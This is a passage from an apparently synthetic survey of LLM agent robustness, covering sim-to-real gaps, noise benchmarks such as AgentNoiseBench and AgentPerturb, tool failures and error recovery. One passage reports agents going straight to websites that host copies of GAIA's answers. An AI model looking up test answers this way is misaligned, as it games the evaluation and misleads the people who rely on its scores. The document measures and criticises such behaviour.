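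Liu and colleagues classify this as an observation gap because only the observation has changed. The user wants the same forecast, the available tools and the correct call are the same, and the weather service works as before. The policy learned mostly from requests where copying the user's words gave a valid input, but copying them from a Chinese request gives an invalid one. The mistake appears in the action, but it comes from what the agent reads. The observation also includes the tool descriptions. In *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, average success fell from 68% to 55% when the tool descriptions changed from English only to a mixture of five languages.

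One could also blame the tool, because the error would vanish if the weather service accepted 纽约, with no change to the request or the agent. The standard instructions in Luo and colleagues' test never told the models to write inputs in English, so the models had to infer this from the English descriptions. Adding an explicit rule to use English reduced these errors, but the models still often broke it. Translating the request into English first generally worked better for Chinese and Hindi, but results still fell short of those for the original English requests, partly because the translation sometimes used a synonym that the exact-match grader rejected.

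Other tools need the opposite behaviour. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, an Amazon study by Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a customer ordering food in Spanish through a system that expects Spanish, so English inputs count as errors. An agent therefore needs to know which language each tool expects, because one that always translated into English would do well on Luo and colleagues' test and badly on this one.

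The experiment compares two tests, so it can be used to estimate G but does not measure it directly. Suppose a company tests a Qwen3-Next-80B agent only in English, then releases it to customers, 30% of whom write in Chinese. If its tools really reject Chinese inputs and the tasks are similar, the error rate rises from 5.5% to 0.7 × 5.5% + 0.3 × 46.5% = 17.8%, a gap of about 12 points. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

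### Why the parts need not add up

G can be split into a fixed number of points for each source, such as observation or action, only if the sources do not affect each other. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 90% of cases in the simulator. It succeeds in 80% with real customers' messages and simulated tools, and also in 80% with simulated messages and real tools. With both real, it succeeds in 55%. The messages then account for 10 points of the 35-point gap if the shop introduces them before the real tools, and for 25 if it introduces them after.

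For example, an agent might be able to find a customer by email address if she misspells her surname, or by surname if the email search times out, but have no way to find her if both happen.

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on five pairs of distortions, applying the two in each pair separately and together. Without distortions, the models succeeded on 97.9% of calls. At medium strength, the less harmful distortion in a pair reduced success to about 89% on average and the more harmful one to 62%, losses of 9 and 36 points. Adding these losses predicts a success rate of 53% for the two together, but the actual rate was only 45%. At high strength, the separate success rates were about 72% and 29%. Adding those losses predicts a combined rate of less than 4%, but the actual rate was 20%. The combined loss can be smaller than the sum of the separate losses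 because a call that would fail under either distortion alone can fail only once when both are present.

The importance of each source also varies with the task. In Zhou and colleagues' test, observation did the least damage, at under 5 points. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that operate a simulated Android phone and found nearly the reverse. Changes to what the agent saw, such as larger text or a rotated screen, did the most damage overall, and delayed or lost taps did the least. This is probably because a language model can understand text despite a typo, whereas the phone agents tapped where buttons used to be, sometimes dozens of times in a row. They usually repeated a tap that had no effect, which is the right response when the tap was lost.

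*AgentPerturb* (2026) reports a similar dependence among office-style tasks. Changes to the written procedures an agent had to follow did the most damage on one set of tasks, while leaving information out of the user's request did by far the most on another. A ranking of the four sources therefore describes a particular set of tasks, and a developer cannot assume that it holds for another agent.

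### Other reasons for a measured gap

An agent's benchmark score can also differ from its success rate in real use when none of the four sources is present.

The test tasks may be easier than the real ones. Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of simple refunds and 50% of disputes, both in the simulator and in the shop. If the benchmark is 80% simple refunds and 20% disputes, the agent scores 82%. If real requests are split evenly between the two, it succeeds on 70%. The 12-point difference comes entirely from the mix of tasks. *Physical AI* calls this distribution shift and lists it separately from gaps in observation and dynamics. It matters to the shop as much as any other loss, but making the simulated tools more realistic would not reduce it. The shop needs to test the agent on more disputes.

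The agent may also have seen the answers during training, because many benchmarks are public and a language model's training text can include their tasks and solutions. Suppose the training text included 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and the agent solves all of those but only 70% of the others. It scores 79% on the benchmark, but would score 70% on new tasks of the same kind. To check for this, the developer can write new tasks for the same simulator. If the score falls to 70% on those too, the nine-point drop isn't caused by differences between the simulator and real customers or tools.

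Different scoring has a similar effect. The simulator may count a refund as a success when the database is correct, while the shop counts only customers who do not complain within a week. If 80 of 100 customers get the right refund but eight of them complain about the wait, the score drops from 80% to 72% without any change in what the agent did. (Automatic graders and people can also disagree when they apply the same rules.)

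Faults in a benchmark can also hide a gap. Some answer keys in τ-bench's original airline tasks are wrong, so a perfect agent would score only about 70%. If that agent's success rate fell to 70% in real use, the two scores would match and no gap would appear.

The formula also assumes that π stays the same, but a company may test one version of a model and release another, or add a program that retries failed calls. A clean measurement needs the same version of the agent, comparable tasks and the same scoring rules in both settings, with enough cases in each that chance does not explain the difference.

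Even then, G is a single number that does not identify its cause. Engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing the environments directly. To find errors in simulated physics, *Physical AI* suggests sending the same commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing their responses. A shop could similarly repeat recorded tool calls on its mock tools and check which responses differ from the real ones.

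### How a robust agent can have a large gap

The ratio R compares an agent's success with and without a perturbation, usually inside one simulator. G compares the simulator with reality. An agent can handle perturbations very well in the simulator and still perform much worse in reality.

Suppose the refund agent gets these results:

| Condition | Success rate | R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, clean | 90% | – |
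| Simulator, misspelled messages | 89% | 0.99 |
| Simulator, tool timeouts | 88% | 0.98 |
| Simulator, renamed data fields | 90% | 1.00 |
| Real shop | 54% | – |

The simulated payment tool pays every refund immediately. In the real shop, any refund over $100 comes back as "pending", and the agent has to make a second call after a manager approves it. The agent takes "pending" to mean the money is on its way and tells the customer so. If 40% of real refunds exceed $100 and the agent handles 90% of the rest correctly, it succeeds in 0.6 × 90% = 54% of cases. Its sim-to-real gap is 90 − 54 = 36 points, although no perturbation lowered its success rate by more than two points.

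The pending refund is also a distortion, but the test did not include it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that robustness "does not itself establish correspondence with reality".

An agent can also have a zero gap but a poor R. Suppose a second shop fills its simulator with messages as careless as the ones its customers really write. Its agent succeeds in 60% of cases both in the simulator and with real customers, so its gap is zero. If the same agent succeeds in 85% of cases when the messages are tidy, R is only 60/85, or about 0.71. A small gap is evidence that the test is realistic, but whether the agent is good enough depends on ψ_r, which is 60% here.

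### Is this a problem that robotics already knows?

Liu and colleagues argue that researchers who work on language-model agents are "reinventing the wheel" by treating unreliable tools and messy requests as a new phenomenon, when robotics has studied the same kind of gap for decades and has methods for reducing it. They propose a research agenda, and the error rates they cite come from Luo and colleagues' experiment.

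The claim holds up well for measurement. Roboticists have long known that a policy can exploit mistakes in its simulator, and that it helps to identify the cause of a failure before trying to fix it. ToolRobustBench gives a small software example. When Zheng and colleagues gave tools obscure names, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 21 of 30 tasks. Adding clear alternative names raised that to 30. On another 30 tasks, with confusing requests, the model also succeeded on 21, and its visible mistakes were often in the tool inputs. Instructions to reason carefully about those inputs changed nothing, because the model had already chosen the wrong tool.

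The case for borrowing robotics' remedies is weaker, because text and tools differ from physics. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a floor is can train a robot on every value between ice and rubber, and the real floor will probably fall in that range. There is no such range for the ways a customer might describe a broken pair of headphones, or for the tools a company might add next year. Small errors can also matter more. A slightly wrong friction value often makes a robot slightly clumsier, while one wrong digit in an order number can bring up another customer's order. But Aljalbout and colleagues point out that some physical systems, such as turbulent air, are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can change the result completely.

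Other differences favour software. A shop can run its real order system on a copy of its database, so the simulated tools can be the same programs as the real ones, whereas a robot laboratory cannot copy a kitchen that exactly. A developer can also tell a software agent in one sentence that a tool expects English, but cannot give a motor controller a verbal explanation of friction. Luo and colleagues' results show, however, that the agent may not comply.

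The biggest difference may be where the policy comes from. Da and colleagues' definition concerns a policy that was trained in the simulator. A language model is trained mostly on text that people wrote for one another, including typos and half-finished sentences, and many developers use the simulator only to test it. Its training therefore covers real messages but often includes little about a particular company's tools. This could explain why typos did so little harm in Zhou and colleagues' test and failing tools did so much. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) likewise finds that faulty tools reduce agents' performance more than faulty user messages do. Its explanation is that an agent can often work out what a user meant but cannot reconstruct facts that a tool failed to deliver.

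Even outside software, the established methods don't always work. In *Sim2Signal*, methods that predict the effect of a delayed action reliably reduced the gap from delay. But for gaps in observation, transition and reward, the same method could improve results in one deployment and make them worse in another. Developers of software agents would therefore have to test each borrowed method on their own tools and customers.

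The evidence for the four categories also comes largely from one group. Hua Wei of Arizona State University co-authored Da and colleagues' survey, Liu and colleagues' agenda, the multilingual experiment, AgentRobustBench and *AndroidReality*. Their shared vocabulary therefore doesn't show that independent researchers have converged on it. The categories are a useful checklist of what might differ between a test and real use. They are less reliable for dividing up a gap, because timeouts, misleading tool descriptions and foreign-language inputs can each fit under more than one category.

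## Noisy instructions and tool responses: what controlled tests find

When an agent fails in real use, it can be hard to tell why, because a vague request, a slow payment service and an unusual order may all occur in the same conversation. Perturbation tests isolate the cause by changing one thing at a time. Three groups published such tests of software agents in 2026. Their results look contradictory at first, because noisy tools did the most damage in one study and almost none in another.

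### How a perturbation test works

The experimenter starts with a task that has a known correct result, such as the $89 refund for the broken headphones, and measures how often the agent completes it in clean conditions. She then alters the text the agent receives from one source. She might rewrite the customer's message to complain about a ruined holiday before mentioning the headphones. Or she could let the order tool run normally and delete the delivery date from its response before the agent reads it. Neither change affects the shop's database, so the correct result is still an $89 refund to the same card. She runs the agent again and compares the two success rates.

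The difficult part is keeping the task solvable. If the deleted date was the only evidence that the headphones arrived within the last 30 days, the agent can't know whether the shop's rules allow the refund. But if the courier's tracking page also shows the date, a good agent can find it there.

In *AgentPerturb*, an October 2026 study from Tencent and several universities, language models do this checking. One model makes the change, and a second must confirm that nothing else changed, the goal and correct answer are the same, at least one route to the answer remains, and the task still runs. If the change removes a fact the agent needs, a simulated user supplies it when the agent asks.

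Mistakes are still possible. In one of the study's examples, the altered request for a programming task names the wrong branch (a parallel version of the code), "release" instead of "main". A grader should not mark an agent wrong for editing the release branch unless something else in the task reveals the error.

### Noise selected to cause failures

For *AgentNoiseBench*, released in February 2026, researchers from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two universities studied logs of real conversations between users and agents. They looked for problems that were both common and costly, and settled on five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise:

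| User messages | Tool responses |
|---|---|
| Vague instructions | The tool fails to run |
| Instructions that contradict each other | Data is missing or cut off |
| Irrelevant detail | Facts are wrong |
| A change of topic | Content points the agent in the wrong direction |
| Questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge | Irrelevant data |

A language model produces the noise while the agent works, by rewriting a message or a tool response before the agent reads it. The team wanted noise that was hard to cope with, so they repeatedly revised the instructions to the noise-writing model, looking for the version that did the most damage:

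θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), provided the task stays solvable

Here θ is the text of the instructions, x is the original message or tool response, G(x; θ) is the noisy version, and L is the drop in a reference agent A's performance. The paper's reference agent is o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The team then fixed the best instructions and used them for every model.

The researchers tested 24 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it acts. The tasks came from τ²-bench; VitaBench, which simulates consumer services such as deliveries; and two collections of search questions. Each model attempted each task four times. The four models in the table used extended reasoning, and the last row averages all 25 entries in the published results.

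| Model | τ²-bench: clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench: clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 61% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 78% | 56% | 47% | 40% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 65% | 57% | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| o3 | 70% | 68% | 57% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
| Average of all entries | 64% | 56% | 42% | 41% | 33% | 32% |

On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered scores by 22 points on average and user noise by 7. On VitaBench, the drops were about 10 and 8 points, and GPT-5.2 lost 8 points with each type of noise. The team's conclusion that tool noise does much more harm therefore depends largely on the τ²-bench results.

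Among the types of user noise, contradictory instructions did the most harm, while vague ones did little. Among tool problems, outright failures did the most harm, bringing average success down to 31%, while missing or surplus data did less.

Noise also hurt most in the middle of a task. The team suggests that an agent is cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but in the middle tends to accept whatever it reads as fact. The refund agent would be most at risk between identifying the customer and deciding whether she qualifies.

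*AgentNoiseBench* also introduces a stricter definition of success. A run counts only if the final result is correct and every step along the way was valid:

success = (final result correct) × (step 1 valid) × (step 2 valid) × …

Each term is 1 or 0, so one bad step makes the whole product zero. Suppose the order tool returns another customer's order and the refund agent reads it out. The customer objects, and the agent finds the right order and refunds $89. τ²-bench would normally count this as a success because the final database is correct, but the run fails under the stricter rule. A shop might prefer the stricter rule because the agent has disclosed another customer's purchase. However, the rule gives no credit for recovering from a mistake, which is a large part of coping with noise.

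The paper's main text does not specify whether the success rates in its results table follow this rule. If the rule applied only to the noisy runs, some of the measured loss would come from harsher scoring.

### Brief faults and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They tested them on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code.

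For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five careless versions of each request. On the airline tasks, the simulated customer also kept writing in the same style for the rest of the conversation.

The fault test interfered with 20% of tool calls. About 90% of the faults were explicit errors: timeouts (30%), server errors (25%), rate-limit errors (20%) and failed connections (15%). The rest were truncated, unreadable or empty responses. None of the faults gave the agent a plausible but false fact.

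They publish their results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, as the ratio R of perturbed to clean accuracy. Princeton's page for GAIA gives these figures for the 15 models:

| Perturbation | Average R | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Changed data formats | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded requests | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

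Faults had little effect on 14 of the 15 models, which all scored 0.95 or higher. The other scored 0.62, but it was a weak model that answered only a third of the questions even in clean conditions. Rewording reduced the average model's correct answers by 18%, and the effect varied widely across models.

Most of the leading models performed almost as well on the airline tasks when requests changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few sensible actions available. However a customer asks to cancel a flight, the agent has to find the booking and call the cancellation tool. In GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different web search, and later steps build on whatever that search finds. Question difficulty had no clear effect on robustness.

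Part of the loss on GAIA may come from how GPT-4o rewrote the questions. GAIA accepts only answers that match the official one almost exactly, so if the rewriting made a detail such as the required unit unclear, an agent could understand the question and still get no credit.

### Whether tools or wording do more harm

GPT-5.2 appears in both studies, so it allows a rough comparison. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, its R was 1.00 for tool faults and 0.87 for reworded requests. Dividing its noisy scores in *AgentNoiseBench* by its clean score gives the equivalent figures for τ²-bench:

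| Study | User messages | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The studies nearly agree about user messages, so the conflict is about tools. (The agreement may be partly luck, since typos and contradictory instructions are quite different problems. The two studies also used different versions of the benchmark, and only *AgentNoiseBench* had extended reasoning switched on.)

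One possible explanation is that visible faults are easier to handle than corrupted content. An error such as "request timed out" shows that something went wrong, whereas a false delivery date looks like any other date. *AgentPerturb* offers some support. It altered the list of tools given to Hunyuan-3-High, a Tencent model. Giving one tool a false description, for instance that a file reader could open only certain types of file, lowered success by 21 percentage points across 19 tests. Removing a tool completely lowered it by only 5 points across another 19. A tool with a false description still works and produces no error message, so the agent has no reason to doubt the description. But the evidence is thin, because these drops represent a net loss of four tasks in the first group and one in the second.

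There is also evidence against this explanation, because agents can do badly even when a fault is obvious. Outright failures, which are usually obvious, were the most harmful kind of tool noise in *AgentNoiseBench*. Error messages also cut accuracy by about 30 points in *AgentRobustBench*.

Severity explains the difference better. Rabanser and colleagues' code retries failed calls automatically, so a fault reaches the agent on only about 2% of its calls. If a task takes ten calls, about 19% of runs contain at least one such fault (1 − 0.979¹⁰), compared with 89% without the automatic retries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The agent can also repeat a failed call, which then has a 98% chance of working. In *AgentNoiseBench*, failures include unavailable tools and unreachable services, and repeating a call to those may not help.

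The high scores for fault robustness are therefore good evidence that agents can handle a rare, brief fault, but little evidence of how they would handle an order system that stays down for an hour. Running the same agents without automatic retries, and then with faults that last several calls, would test this explanation directly.

The remaining explanation is that *AgentNoiseBench* selected noise that probably does more damage than ordinary problems would. But it did this for both user messages and tool responses, so selection alone does not explain why only the tool results differ. Selection might explain the difference if noise in tool responses can do more harm, since a rewritten message has to keep the customer's goal, while a rewritten response can contain invented facts.

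It is also odd that o3 kept 81% of its clean successes under tool noise on τ²-bench, the largest share of any model, even though the noise was designed to disrupt it. Either o3 is unusually robust, or the search for harmful instructions did little to make the noise more disruptive. Comparing the selected noise with noise from the first, unrevised instructions would help settle this.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different problems under similar names. Occasional timeouts pose little risk to a shop whose software already retries failed calls. Long outages and tools that return wrong information are bigger risks.

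### Missing facts and misleading instructions

*AgentPerturb* introduces noise into the user's request, the tool descriptions and two further places: the written procedures an agent has to follow, and the earlier conversation or notes it carries into a task. In each of the four places, the researchers removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something wrong, which gives 12 combinations.

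The researchers tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks that use several software applications and are graded pass or fail. Every model attempted each task once in clean conditions and once with each of the 12 kinds of noise. The capability index in the table is a general score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

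| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents: clean | With noise | Toolathlon: clean | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
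| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |

Every model did worse with noise on both benchmarks. The average score fell by 22% on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on APEX-Agents without noise but the seventh best with it.

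The figures for individual models are less certain than the averages, because each clean score comes from a single attempt at 25 tasks. Qwen3.8-Max's 12% on Toolathlon means it solved three tasks, so one more or one fewer would change its measured loss considerably. Kimi-K3 appears to be the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but its clean score there is 28 points below that of the older Kimi-K2.6. If bad luck explains part of that gap, Kimi-K3's true loss is larger than the one point in the table. Chance is a much less likely explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall of 41 points.

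On Toolathlon, missing facts in the user's request did by far the most damage. When such a fact appears nowhere else, the agent can recover only by asking for it, so this result partly measures whether agents ask questions. On APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures did only slightly more damage than several other kinds of noise.

One of the study's examples shows how an agent can go wrong when the missing fact is still within reach. The task asks how much value a buyer gains by acquiring a company. Investors value the buyer at X times its yearly earnings. The buyer pays Y times the earnings of the target company, which are Z. After the purchase, investors value those earnings at the buyer's higher multiple, so the gain is

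(X − Y) × Z = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

The researchers deleted X from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the target's earnings. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the company, not the gain. The request had told it to hold the buyer's multiples constant, a clear hint that it needed them, but the agent dismissed the instruction as irrelevant.

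The researchers also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with noise after succeeding without it. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly and then gave up. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry on with it.

These runs are all failures of one model, so they can't show how often voicing a doubt leads to recovery. Only ten came from APEX-Agents, where the model lost as much score over 300 noisy runs as it would have by failing about 120 tasks.

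Noise can make an agent use more tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge) even when it succeeds. For Hunyuan-3-High, the average successful run used 73% more tokens with noise than without. The median barely changed, so the increase came from a few runs in which the agent kept repeating steps without making progress. A company would miss this cost if it tracked only success rates, and would underestimate it if it budgeted for the typical run.

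### What holds for current models

The dashboard's four newest models, released between February and May 2026, fit the pattern of the older ones. They are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models had an R of 0.99 or 1.00 for tool faults and between 0.86 and 0.91 for reworded requests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an R of 1.00 for both faults and rewording, and 0.92 for changed data formats, which corresponds to a loss of fewer than two of the 26 tasks.

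The dashboard also describes a flaw that could have distorted the GAIA results. In earlier runs, many agents went straight to websites that host copies of GAIA's answers. The Princeton team has since blocked the common ones. An agent that found a copy by searching for a question's exact words might have failed to find it once the question was reworded. It would then have looked sensitive to wording only because it could no longer find the answer online.

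*AgentPerturb* tests more recent models, such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, and finds that models from the second half of 2026 still perform worse when requests lack facts, procedures contain errors or tool descriptions are false. None of the three studies includes later releases from the same companies.

The evidence about corrupted tool responses is older. The newest model in *AgentNoiseBench* is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. *AgentPerturb* changed tool descriptions but not tool responses, and Rabanser and colleagues injected almost only open faults. The loss of 20 points or more from bad tool responses on τ²-bench was therefore measured on models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models may do better or worse.

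### Whether more capable models are more robust

All three studies suggest a modest tendency for stronger models to be more robust, with large exceptions.

In *AgentPerturb*, the three models that scored highest on the capability index lost 8% of their APEX-Agents score on average, compared with 27% for the other seven. On Toolathlon, the losses were 17% and 35%. But calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between capability and robustness across all ten models is only about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon (1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly). With ten models, correlations of that size can easily arise by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4% of its score and the other 47%.

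*AgentNoiseBench* shows a similar tendency on τ²-bench. The 12 entries with the highest clean scores kept about 70% of their successes under tool noise, compared with about 61% for the other 13.

The team is more pessimistic about extended reasoning. They report that models using it were less robust in most settings, and suggest that these models construct elaborate arguments to make sense of false information. Their own success rates on τ²-bench do not fit this well. Of the eight models tested both with and without extended reasoning, six kept a larger share of their successes under tool noise when it was on. On the search questions, reasoning models kept a smaller share of their successes than the others did, 78% compared with 82%. Extended reasoning may help when an agent can check a claim with another tool or with the customer, and do harm when the agent can only reason further about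 bad evidence, but the study did not test this.

Rabanser and colleagues also find that larger models are generally more robust. Newer models are not always much more robust than their predecessors. On the airline tasks, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google shows overall robustness rising from 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.97 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

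The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists a robustness of 0.98 for this small 2024 model, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97, although Claude 3 Haiku completes only about a fifth of the tasks.

Strong models do usually have higher success rates with noise, and that rate matters more to someone choosing an agent. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest noisy score on both of *AgentPerturb*'s benchmarks. Clean scores are a less dependable guide. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score on APEX-Agents, but its noisy score was 34 points lower than GPT-5.6-Sol's.

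## Unexpected change during a task, and recovery from it

In most tests that alter a single message or tool response, the agent's original plan still works. If a refund tool times out on one call in five, the underlying situation hasn't changed, so trying again usually works. But if the customer's bank closed her card this morning, retrying an $89 refund to that card will never work, and the agent needs a different plan.

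One timeout doesn't show which kind of problem the agent has, but several in a row do. Suppose a working payment service times out on 20% of calls at random, and that in 1% of conversations the service is down, so every call times out. After one timeout, the probability that the service is down is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 5%.

After three timeouts in a row it is 56%, and after five it is 97%. The agent should therefore retry a few times and then look for another route. A change also makes old observations less useful. An agent can combine several noisy readings to get a better estimate, but if a colleague cancelled the order two minutes ago, earlier readings of its status are out of date.

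### The steps of recovery

To recover from the closed card, the refund agent first has to notice that the payment failed. That is easy if the tool returns "card closed", but hard if it returns "accepted" and the bank rejects the payment an hour later. The agent then has to work out the cause, because a closed card, a mistyped number and a broken payment service need different responses. Next it has to find another way to refund the customer that the shop's rules allow, such as a gift card. It may also have to correct earlier steps, such as its promise that the money would reach her card by Friday. If it can't find an allowed alternative, or can't tell what happened, it should stop and ask a colleague.

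In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, to find where recovery breaks down. In 68 runs, the agents' own record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven of those. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never completely removed the mistake that had caused it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents ended up in the same loop.

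These figures make recovery look rarer than it is, because the sample contains only failures and a run in which the agents recovered fully would usually have succeeded. Wang and colleagues also haven't checked how closely human readers would agree with Claude's records.

Some problems produce no error message. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply. It was still waiting when the run ended 81 turns later. Two of the responses it had received contained evidence of its mistake, but it never noticed or stopped to check.

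### Why small disturbances can cause large falls

If a task needs N steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent finishes the task with probability pᴺ. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks. If a disturbance lowers the per-step rate to 97%, it finishes 5%. The robustness ratio R is 0.98 for a single step but about 0.13 for the whole task.

Repairing errors can offset a drop in per-step accuracy. If an agent gets 97% of steps right and catches and repairs two thirds of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it again finishes 37% of tasks.

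How quickly an agent repairs an error also matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a mistake occurs on 3% of steps, and each further step with the mistake uncorrected has a 5% chance of causing irreversible failure. Without repair, about 10% of 100-step tasks avoid irreversible failure. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing the mistake, about 60% do. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why an agent benefits from checking an order number before the payment as well as after it.

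The steps in a real task are not independent, partly because a language model reads its own earlier errors as part of the conversation, which makes further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In its experiments, inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier steps made models less accurate on later ones. From labelled failures, it estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA's research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on text-based household tasks, though it cautions that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

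Wang and colleagues cite another example from an early coding agent based on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that difference may be because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

The formula can be too pessimistic when failures share a cause. Suppose the order service is down during 3% of tasks, every step of those tasks fails, and every step of the other tasks succeeds. Each step still fails 3% of the time on average, but the agent finishes 97% of its tasks instead of the 5% the formula gives. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not an established law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

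### Tools that fail openly or silently

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how nine models replan when a tool breaks. They built 270 simulated tools, for jobs such as booking flights and converting currencies, and 400 tasks that each need several of them. Every task has a clean version and four versions with a fault:

- In a brief open failure, the first call returns an error such as "service temporarily unavailable", and a retry works.
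- In a permanent open failure, the tool returns an error such as "tool permanently removed" every time.
- In a brief silent failure, the first call returns a false result without an error message, and a retry returns the right one.
- In a permanent silent failure, the tool keeps returning false results.

The false results had to be ones that common sense could detect, such as negative prices, or Tokyo's weather in response to a request for Beijing's. If a tool was permanently broken, the agent had to use a substitute. If there wasn't one, it had to stop and report the problem, which counted as success.

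Each model ran the faulty tasks once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning that tools may fail. The warning also included instructions to check whether results made sense and to stop if the agent could not complete a step. The table gives success rates for five of the models, without and then with the warning.

| Model | Clean | Brief, open | Permanent, open | Brief, silent | Permanent, silent |
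|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% / 76% | 27% / 40% | 6% / 28% | 6% / 25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% / 66% | 33% / 37% | 8% / 15% | 9% / 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% / 65% | 30% / 43% | 7% / 43% | 9% / 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% / 71% | 35% / 47% | 12% / 26% | 10% / 20% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 37% / 44% | 23% / 25% | 10% / 9% | 7% / 9% |

Silent errors were by far the most harmful, even though a person would have spotted them easily. Open errors can also do great damage if they last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only two points to brief open errors but 35 to permanent ones. This supports the idea that duration explains why outright tool failures were so harmful in *AgentNoiseBench* and almost harmless in Rabanser and colleagues' test.

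The agents were much better at switching tools than at stopping. When a tool was permanently and openly broken, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 68% of the tasks that offered a simple substitute, but on only 5% of those where it should have stopped. The warning raised these rates to 75% and 39%. In one run, a model recognised that a result was corrupt but still called the next tool.

Model size helped less with recovery from faults than with clean tasks. Among the six open-weight models (those anyone can download), a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points on clean tasks but only 5 points in recovery rate. Differences in training could explain some of this gap, since there were so few models and they came from several companies.

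A less obvious false value, such as a price of $79 instead of $89, should be harder to catch. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents flagged open errors in 91% of trials and plausible wrong values in 59%. The 59% is higher than the success rates for silent errors in the table, but flagging an error is only the first step of recovery.

### A game whose rules change midway

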